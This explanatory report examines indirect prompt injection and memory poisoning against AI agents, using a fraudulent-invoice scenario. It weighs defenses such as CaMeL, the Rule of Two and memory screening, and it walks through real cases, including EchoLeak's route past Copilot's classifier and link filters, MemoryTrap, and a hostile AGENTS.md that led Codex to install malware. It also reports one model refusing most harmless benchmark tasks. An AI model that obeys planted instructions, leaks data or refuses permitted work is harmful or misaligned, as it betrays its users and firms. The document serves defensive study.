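Defenders can accept all this and still consider a lower rate of successful attacks worth having. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* argues that several layers of defense force attackers to use methods that either take more resources or are easier to spot. Google combines training with detectors, removal of suspicious links, warnings and requests for user confirmation. Nasr and colleagues don't contradict this, since they studied whether the defenses could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

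By this formula, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate per attempt needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Lowering the rate to 0.2 percent raises the number to 347. Each extra email gives a detector or an employee another chance to notice the campaign and block the sender.

That argument is weaker when attempts cost almost nothing. If the accounts agent obeys 0.2 percent of hostile invoices and pays 18,400 euros each time, each invoice is worth an average of 36.80 euros to the fraudster. At 1 percent, it would be worth 184 euros, but an email costs far less than either amount. A lower rate deters the fraudster only if failed attempts get him caught or blocked, and he can avoid that risk by rehearsing on a private copy until he sends the final version.

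We can use Dai and colleagues' tests to roughly check how well layers of defense combine. In the set of 75 cases, GRAFT succeeded 88 percent of the time against an undefended model. The table shows its percentage success rate against each defense.

| Defense | GRAFT's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Reminder of the user's request | 87 |
| MELON | 81 |
| The five detectors | 72 |
| Filters on the tool's inputs and outputs | 64 |
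| All of them together | 51 |

If each layer had stopped the same share of attacks regardless of the others, the combined rate would have been about 48 percent. Together the layers worked almost as well as independent ones would have, which supports Google's case for using several. But each was weak against this attack. The same combination cut the success rates of four of the cruder attacks to zero, from between 52 and 77 percent.

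Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. Within 200 attempts on the graphical interface, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 79 to 57 percent, according to VentureBeat. They caught some of what the model missed, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more often than not.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the NCSC takes much the same view. SecurityWeek notes that Google DeepMind doesn't promise its training will stop every adaptive attack.

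Results published since then make the problem look more tractable. In Anthropic's reports of Gray Swan's tests, the lowest success rate for a single attack attempt fell from 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5 to 0.2 percent for Opus 5 within about eight months, although the tests may not have been identical. If that trend continues, indirect prompt injection could become a rare failure in ordinary use, as The Decoder's headline about browser agents suggests.

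But no test of this kind can show that the remaining rate is zero. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defense is broken. A firm that lets its agent make payments therefore has to decide what should happen when the model obeys the invoice.

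## Whether system design can contain a misled agent

Some systems are designed on the assumption that the model will occasionally follow instructions in a tampered invoice, and they use ordinary software to limit what happens next. Unlike a filter, this software doesn't have to recognize an attack, because the firm decides in advance which actions may follow from which sources of information.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

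CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. The idea goes back to Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress toward a robust solution before CaMeL.

In the design described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a planning model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions. It uses these to write a short Python program that specifies every tool call the agent may make. The planning model never sees what the tools return.

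A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as the date in an email. A hidden instruction can change the value it returns, but the model has no tools, so the instruction can't make it send or delete anything.

An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result as a variable, with a label that records where the value came from. The label follows the value through later calculations. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy, which might, for example, forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot.

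Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only paths the program already contains. Untrusted data can still determine which path it takes. If the program pays urgent bills today and other bills on Friday, an invoice marked "urgent" can bring a payment forward, but it can't add a new kind of action.

### The invoice under CaMeL

When the clerk asks the accounts agent to pay the week's invoices, the planning model might write these steps for each one:

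```
invoice = open_invoice()
details = quarantined_model(invoice, "supplier and amount due")
account = look_up_account(details.supplier)
pay(account, details.amount)
```

In the hidden-text case, the planning model never reads the invoice, and the program gets the account number from the lookup service, so the hidden instruction fails. The hidden text could still corrupt the supplier's name or the amount, because the quarantined model reads the whole PDF. The firm would need policies for those values too, such as paying only approved suppliers and only amounts that match a purchase order.

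The result also depends on the program. The clerk didn't say where to find the account numbers, so another planning model might write a program that takes them from the invoice. The quarantined model could then return the fraudster's number, and only a policy against using account numbers from invoices would stop the payment.

In the false-lookup case, the lookup service returns the fraudster's account number, and the interpreter correctly labels it as coming from that service. If the policy accepts account numbers from the service, the payment goes through. If it doesn't, the interpreter has to block every payment or ask the clerk about each one.

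Whether the design can contain a false stored note depends on how the agent reads its memory. If the agent reads notes through a tool, the interpreter can label them, but the label will identify the email as the source only if the software saved that source with the note. If the software copies notes into the prompt, as HERMES does, the planning model may treat the false bank details as trusted.

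### What the separation costs

In earlier tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defenses on five models, using an attack that a language model rewrote over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

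The adaptive attack worked much better against filters. PIGuard had stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28 percent of the time. Rewording an attack helps little against CaMeL because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how the text reads. Ma and colleagues add that this holds only if the policies are correct.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests the drop will shrink as models get better at planning, although five models are too few to establish a trend. One of the researchers, Ilia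 Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens an invoice and finds a reminder for a bill already paid can check the payment history, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that check. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added this to all the tool descriptions.

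In some runs, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The main agent's program continued as if it had the right data. The planning model didn't notice this honest mistake because it was kept away from untrusted text.

Less restrictive designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes by less. Progent limits an agent's tool calls with a policy, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, who also developed ROPE, each design lowered task completion by at most 7 points, and attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time.

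The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sort requests into those that specify everything, those that leave a detail to a document, such as paying the bill in a named file, and those that leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With no defense, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 88 percent of cases where the action was open, compared with 64 and 43 percent for the other two kinds.

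Progent also resisted attacks when requests were open, but often because its policy for those requests allowed only tools that read data. An agent with only those tools can't carry out the attacker's action, but it presumably can't do much of the to-do list either.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several work together. They built a system in which a main agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' information to an outsider, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

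The database agent and the main agent followed their programs, but the main agent's message to the notification agent included the summary with the planted instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the message as its user's request and added an email to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handled as untrusted data reached the next as a trusted instruction.

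They also prove that in any system where agents can put tool results into ordinary messages to each other and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan.

The multi-CaMeL defense splits each message between agents into two parts. One holds the instruction and can't contain anything derived from a tool result. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't read. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

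The researchers tested security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time with no defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Without a defense, 36 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none did against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

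The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences. Suppose a program starts with "hold payment" set to "no" and changes it only if an email reports a dispute. Even if the value stays "no", it depends on the email, but the interpreter may still label it trusted. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it uses the same interpreter.

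Other researchers are adapting the design to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

### Keeping three powers apart

A simpler approach, which needs no second model or labels, is to limit what the agent can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can find a planted instruction, collect secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this sequence.

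Meta's Agents Rule of Two generalizes this idea. As McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security firm Sophos, the rule allows an agent at most two of three powers: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems and changing something outside itself.

The accounts agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices, uses the firm's financial records and makes payments. The firm could comply by having the agent prepare payments for a clerk to send. Alternatively, it could stop the agent from reading invoices and let it make payments based only on orders that employees had entered. Either change would save the firm less labor than it had hoped.

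McKerchar writes that the abilities companies want from agents also make the agents vulnerable, and that pilot projects fail when restrictions are too tight. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The researchers openly accept a similar trade-off between ability and security, and their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

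The trifecta describes data theft, so avoiding it doesn't prevent every harmful action. An agent that reads public price lists and orders office supplies needs no private data, but a false price list could still lead it to order from a fraudster. The Rule of Two would also permit this agent, unless the firm counted the ordering system as sensitive.

Memory creates another gap if a firm applies the rule to each session separately. An agent might read email and save a note in one session, then make payments in another without opening any email. Neither session combines all three powers, but the note carries a stranger's claim from the first into the second. The firm would have to treat memory as untrusted input or control what goes into it.

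### Controlling what an agent remembers

The narrowest policy limits memory to a few kinds of harmless information. The accounts agent could save a supplier's preferred payment date but never its bank details. This would block the false note, but the agent would need another source for genuine changes to those details.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a broader policy. They first attacked an office assistant with emails and calendar invitations that mostly stated false facts or made polite requests. One claimed that a colleague's email address had changed. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored the attacker's content 98 percent of the time, and it altered their later behavior about 60 percent of the time. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85 percent of the versions worded as orders but only 6 percent of the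 politer ones.

Their defense, AM-Sentry, checks entries when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. The researchers compared three write policies. In the loosest, a language model simply decides whether an entry might be useful. In the middle one, a model scores the entry from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and ordinary code calculates two values:

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

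*U* is the entry's usefulness, based on its likely value for future tasks (*u*) and its reliability (*r*). *V* is the risk, based on the type of entry (*t*) and how well the system can identify its origin (*o*). The agent saves the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2, which gives the following results.

| Entry from an untrusted email | Type score *t* | Risk *V* | Passes the risk check? |
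|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 1.0 | 0.80 | No |
| A description of a workflow | 0.7 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Contact information | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes |
| A fact | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This formula catches instructions but treats facts as harmless, whatever their source. A supplier's new account number would pass the risk check as a fact or as contact information. If the model rated it essential but unreliable, its usefulness score would be 0.6, and the agent would save it.

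The strictest policy works better because it directly checks whether an entry could cause harm. It also checks whether the entry contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A second model then checks for signs that an attacker has misled the first. This policy admitted an average of 15 percent of the poisoned entries with three of the four models, but 77 percent with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

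When the agent retrieves memories, AM-Sentry removes those that are irrelevant, contain instructions, record unverifiable claims from untrusted outsiders or contradict trusted information. With both this screen and the strictest policy, attacks succeeded less than 12 percent of the time on the three stronger models and 20 percent on Llama.

Usefulness fell only slightly. With the A-MEM memory system, scores from 0 to 1 for how closely the agent's answers matched reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for three of the models. The share of correct tool calls stayed about the same. Torres and colleagues measured this on a simulated work week that included genuine changes to deadlines and other details, a better test than one where nothing changes.

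But an average can hide failures on the entries that matter most. A screen that removes contradictions may also remove a supplier's genuine new bank details, because they contradict the old ones. The researchers chose the formula's weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defense. The 12 percent figure is probably optimistic, because adaptive attacks have often defeated other defenses that rely on language models.

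AM-Sentry also uses a language model to score an entry's origin, so an outsider's email that imitates an internal one might get a better score than it should. It would be more reliable for the mail software to label each message with its sender and attach that label to everything the agent derives from the message. Qu and colleagues require such labels to persist across sessions.

Compaction makes this harder because the model merges text from many sources into one summary. The software could give the whole summary the label of its least trusted source, but a single email from a stranger would then make all of it untrusted. Summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately would avoid this, although the agent might miss connections between the two.

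An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do harm. A two-week limit would have deleted the accounts agent's three-week-old note before Monday's payment. It would also delete useful notes, and the fraudster could send the email again.

### Which defenses protect which property

Qu and colleagues compared 11 defenses using their four integrity properties. In the table, "full" means they consider the protection provable, and "partial" means an attacker could feasibly get around it.

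| Defense | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed for rules in its policy | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
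| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The first six defenses mainly control which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, and they rely on the tools working as described. The other five protect OpenClaw, whose users install add-ons written by strangers. These defenses inspect the add-ons or restrict their access, but an add-on can still misuse the access it has. A firm could combine CaMeL with one of these five, but that still wouldn't fully protect the tools or the agent's judgment.

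CaMeL's two "full" ratings apply only to its design, and only to one agent at a time. An interpreter implementing that design can miss indirect influences. The data-flow rating also depends on someone writing a suitable policy for each tool, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical when there are many third-party tools.

An agent's judgment can still be manipulated because the agent has to read the material it judges. If a CaMeL agent reviewed a paper, the quarantined model would read it. If the author's boasting inflated that model's score, the interpreter would correctly label where the score came from and pass it on. The detectors rated "partial" help only when the manipulation includes an instruction or a pattern they recognize.

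### Asking a person first

If software can't judge the evidence, a firm can require a person to approve important actions. This works well when the agent proposes something nobody requested. A clerk who asked for a summary of her email will probably notice a request to forward her files to a stranger.

Approval is a much weaker defence against a false account number. The clerk sees a request to pay the right supplier 18,400 euros for an invoice she told the agent to pay. If she checks the account number in the lookup service, she finds the same false record, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility result applies to her too.

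She does better with information that the agent lacks. The approval screen could show the account the firm paid last time, when the account number changed and where the new one came from. To expose the fraud, she would still need to call the supplier on a phone number from an old contract.

McKerchar warns that people who get too many approval requests, for example 50 a day, approve them by reflex. He recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving human attention for rare, irreversible ones. If one payment in a hundred goes to a new account and the clerk is asked only about those, she would get one request instead of the hundred she would get if she had to approve every payment.

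McKerchar also recommends passkeys, which tie each approval to a particular request and a person's fingerprint or face, so that an agent can't fake or reuse an approval. A passkey proves that the clerk approved the payment, but she may still have had no good reason to approve it.

### What products had adopted by late 2026

McKerchar found in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The software he listed included Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues were still testing the design on benchmarks.

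Less ambitious separation is more common. Jing and colleagues describe a trend toward separating the model that makes decisions from the software that carries them out, with Anthropic's managed agents as one example. According to McKerchar, most agent products offer some kind of sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach. Users often have to turn it on themselves, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw.

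A sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work. The accounts agent must be able to make payments, so it can still pay the fraudster from inside a sandbox.

McKerchar therefore recommends "sealed tools" for sensitive systems. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few fixed fields, while a separate program holds the password and makes the request. He found no single project that provided all the parts, so firms have to assemble them themselves.

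For payments, the agent could be allowed to provide only a supplier's reference number from the firm's own ledger, and a separate program would find the supplier's account number there. An invoice or a false lookup result then couldn't change where the money went, unless someone had already copied a false account number into the ledger.

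## What has happened outside the laboratory, and what security teams could see

Researchers have used planted text to mislead several widely used assistants, and defenders have found similar text in circulation. Confirmed losses are much harder to find. A firm deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know whether that is because attacks are rare or because victims don't notice them.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

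EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security firm Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack step by step.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request, which gets it past Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves it along with internal files. Copilot then follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive information from its context window into a web address in its answer.

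Microsoft had anticipated such links, and its software removed them from Copilot's answers, but it did not catch a format that puts the address at the end of the text instead of beside the link. The attacker used that format and made the link an image, which the chat window loads without a click. The window accepted images only from approved sites, so he routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and the service passed the data to his server. Lan and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own list of permitted domains.

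The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not show where the trouble came from. The attacker's server would have logged a request from Microsoft or from the employee's own address. The company's network log would presumably have shown only a request to Microsoft Teams, which is unlikely to raise suspicion.

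Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since the attack has no known victims.

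### Whether the patch removed the cause

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, which closes the route by which the data left. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These options come closer to removing the cause, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads, but customers who use them get less help with outside mail.

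A later attack on Copilot suggests that the EchoLeak patch left the underlying cause in place. In 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance describes as a chain of three weaknesses. The attack began with a link containing a prompt for Copilot's search, and one click could expose emails, security codes and stored files. SearchLeak used a different route from EchoLeak, so it didn't defeat the patch, but Copilot was still acting on a stranger's text and still had a way to send data out.

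Where the agent runs also affects what a company can see. ShadowLeak, another attack developed by researchers, used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it, and again there was no evidence of victims.

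### A form field and a memory file

The attack on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, required even less access than sending an email. Capsule Security showed that an attacker could type instructions into a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, this text overrode the agent's system instructions and made it send data out through an email tool. Adversa adds that the product's controls detected the leak but didn't block it.

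Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in January 2026. Claw Times reports that, according to Capsule, the patch didn't fully stop data from leaving, but this account is secondhand and should be treated with some caution. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covers a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described", and it made human confirmation the default for actions that involve email. The confirmation may be more useful than the fix because it also applies to scenarios that nobody has described yet.

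Cisco found a method, called MemoryTrap, for poisoning the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code. The poisoning affected every project on the computer and survived a restart. According to Dark Reading, the attack used a command that runs automatically when a programmer installs a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The command wrote to the agent's memory file. The agent could then put passwords directly into code, choose insecure packages and pass compromised changes to other developers.

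Like ToolJack, MemoryTrap requires the attacker's code to run on the victim's computer first, so it isn't a case of misleading an agent without a break-in. But a malware scanner could remove the package that planted the poisoned note and leave the note in the agent's memory.

Cisco says that Anthropic responded by removing the capability from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. The change seems to take away the authority that the memory file's text had, but it doesn't stop other programs from writing to the file. Experts told Dark Reading that memory files remain an unsolved weakness.

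### What defenders have found in circulation

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts put an entire sales pitch into memory. Website owners can add such a button with free software.

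The prompt arrives in the user's own message, so a model trained to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a web page is likely to follow it.

Microsoft's count is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. The researchers counted prompts, not people who clicked or memories that changed, and they say the effect varied between assistants and over time. Their examples of damage, such as a finance chief signing a large contract based on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

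Microsoft also published queries that security teams can use to search emails, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A match shows that someone received or clicked such a link. An investigator has to open that user's memory settings to learn whether the assistant saved anything. The queries would miss a prompt that avoids the listed words, and they can reach back only 30 days.

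Microsoft says researchers could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviors in Copilot, but there was no single flaw to patch, since ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok also accept prompts through links. SearchLeak started with the same kind of link, so both marketers and data thieves can use the feature.

A more plainly criminal attempt used AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents check for developers' instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a hostile version on a customer's computer. The attacker had disguised it as engineering guidelines and written it to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. Nobody knows how the file got there, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's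 approval.

In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts, usually with a harmless program in place of the real one. A different file that the researchers wrote for Claude Code succeeded about half the time. These rates are far higher than those in the developers' published tests, probably because agents are supposed to follow such files, whereas the published tests mostly put the attack in material that agents should treat as information. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

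TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* quotes the researchers' view that the agents are working as designed, which leaves the companies no bug to patch. The case involved one file on one computer and was reported by a firm that sells protection, so it can't show how common such attacks are. The attack also ended in conventional malware, although text alone was enough to get the agent to install it.

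OX Security, another security vendor, looked for suspicious components among 542,207 pieces of open-source software between July and October 2026. The figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* show that planted instructions are now at least as common as hostile code in some places where agents get their tools.

| Type of component | Flagged components with prompt injection or tool poisoning | Flagged components with code that runs on installation or import |
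|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Agent skills | 26% | 0% |

These are shares of components that OX had already flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a given server is hostile. Surapani and colleagues recommend a standard defense, recording a hash of each tool's definition to detect later changes. But OX also found that 82 percent of what appear to be the flagged MCP servers were malicious in the first version it saw, so comparing later versions against a hash of that one would not expose them.

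### How much harm is documented

Published accounts of these incidents don't identify anyone who lost data or money. Public reports of confirmed losses caused by a poisoned memory or a false tool result are hard to find.

Attacks on Meta's account-recovery assistant are a borderline case because the attackers spoke to the assistant directly and didn't plant anything for it to read. The case is closer to that of Quarkslab's medical assistant, which gave one patient another patient's records on request.

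David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers aren't yet using memory poisoning widely. He says most demonstrations have come from researchers, which gives companies time to prepare. His assessment fits the record if the 31 companies promoting themselves aren't counted as attackers.

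But Kasabji also points out that ordinary controls may find no trace of such an attack. If a false note in an agent's memory led a firm to pay a fraudster, the firm would probably record it as invoice fraud and might never check the memory. The absence of reports is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for ransomware, where victims receive a ransom demand.

Suppose that one in 50 successful attacks is recognized and made public. After 50 attacks, there would be a 36 percent chance of no public report. After 500, the chance would be about one in 24,000. If that guess is roughly right, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against a large wave of successful attacks, but not against a few dozen.

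### How the cases get classified

Vulnerability numbers cover flaws in products. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record of the Copilot Studio flaw, lists the cause as command injection, in which a program treats input as a command, and its title gives the result, information disclosure. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and no impact on integrity. The score therefore reflects the leak but not that a stranger had taken over the agent's instructions. In an agent that makes payments, the same weakness could do more damage than the score suggests.

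According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

Neither a false account number in a lookup service nor the hostile AGENTS.md file would probably get a vulnerability number, because every program involved worked as designed. A security team that relies on vulnerability notices would not hear about either.

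Other lists classify the type of attack instead of the product. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" as ASI06 among its ten risks for agents. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* explains that the item covers both an agent's stored context and the collections it searches, so it includes false notes as well as false documents in an archive. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the entry also classifies MemoryTrap under ASI06. A false reply that the agent uses once and never saves is harder to classify.

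One attack can also need several labels. Using MITRE's catalogs of attack techniques, Microsoft classified the hidden recommendations as a malicious link, a prompt injection and a poisoned memory. Several labels are more useful to an investigator than one, because each step of the attack leaves evidence in a different place.

### Why delay makes an investigation harder

An investigator usually starts with the harmful action and works backward. *From snapshots to stories* fairly describes what two Canadian researchers recommend.

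The phrase comes from an article republished by Stuff, in which a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes research with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They argue that a security team should follow an agent through a whole series of interactions instead of judging single moments.

The two researchers examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that waited for a trigger, or that changed the agent's behavior gradually, could get past checks of individual steps until their effects appeared. In some attacks, the agent's behavior looked worrying, then improved before the attack developed. A team that saw the improvement might have closed the case. The article gives no detection rates and the attacks were simulated, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show how often real investigators would be fooled.

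Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes a separate simulation in which eight virtual worlds, each with ten agents, ran for 16 days. In one case, agents reopened a malicious address from memory about 46 hours after the attack, which gives an idea of the delay. Some agents recognized dangerous content and warned others about it, yet continued to use it.

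According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), checking a single turn can't reveal both the poisoning and the later action. An investigator needs records of what the agent read when it wrote the note and which notes it read before it paid.

Even with both records, proving which memory caused the payment can be difficult. One method is to remove a retrieved memory, run the task again and see whether the action changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes a separate replay for each memory, so 20 retrieved notes would need 20 replays. Each replay might have to be repeated several times because a model's answers vary. The method can also fail if two notes contain the same false account number, since removing one leaves the other to cause the same payment.

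A simpler approach is to search the logs for a pattern. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks in which an agent consults its memory and then sends data out. A rule based on this sequence ranked an attack above a harmless run about 96 percent of the time. The rule did well with agents that seldom consulted memory during harmless work, but the accounts agent checks its notes before every payment, so a similar rule would flag every payment.

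The rule also works only if the log records memory searches. In one test with GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in all 80 attacks where the agent searched its memory with a tool, and in none of the 141 where the software supplied the memories automatically. The paper describes this result as only suggestive, because too few of the runs were independent. If it holds, an agent like OpenClaw, which searches its memory with a tool, would be easier to investigate than one like HERMES, which copies its memory into the system prompt.

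### Recovery when there is no password to change

After an ordinary account theft, a firm changes the password and ends the intruder's sessions, but neither step removes a false note from an agent's memory. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognize and consider clearing the memory if they have clicked a questionable link. A review can catch an entry that praises an unfamiliar company, but it is less likely to catch a false note about a real supplier's bank details, which looks like something the agent should have saved.

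Deleting that note would also leave behind any entries that had spread from it. Yang and colleagues compare the memory before and after the attack session to tell the original entries from later ones. A firm that keeps regular copies of its agent's memory could do the same. It could also restore a copy from before the attack, but would lose every legitimate note made since.

The poison may have spread beyond a single agent. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a poisoned entry can reach other users' conversations and helper agents when they share context. He recommends keeping provenance records, setting expiry dates and preparing to quarantine corrupted data quickly. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security vendor Forcepoint proposes storing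 each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. If those details survived compaction, the affected firm could find every note that came from the fraudster's email.

Researchers have begun to test cleanup as well as attacks. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows an attacker's content from the first write to memory, through later use, to cleanup. It changes only the memory system between runs so that the results are comparable. Every combination of agent software and model it tested was susceptible to memory attacks.

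Some cases also call for conventional repairs. In Forever's test on Claude Code, the planted file redirected the agent's traffic and exposed the user's login token, so a victim would have to revoke the token. In the Codex attack, the agent changed settings that apply to the whole computer. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would leave those settings in place, and every later session would run the attacker's command.

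The firm must then deal with what the agent has already done. In the accounts example, it must identify every payment the agent has made since saving the false note, confirm the account numbers with the suppliers through a separate channel, and ask the bank to recall any money sent to the wrong account. The firm must also check the records the agent can edit. If the agent copied the fraudster's account number into the supplier ledger, the next payment could go to him even after the firm had wiped the agent's memory.
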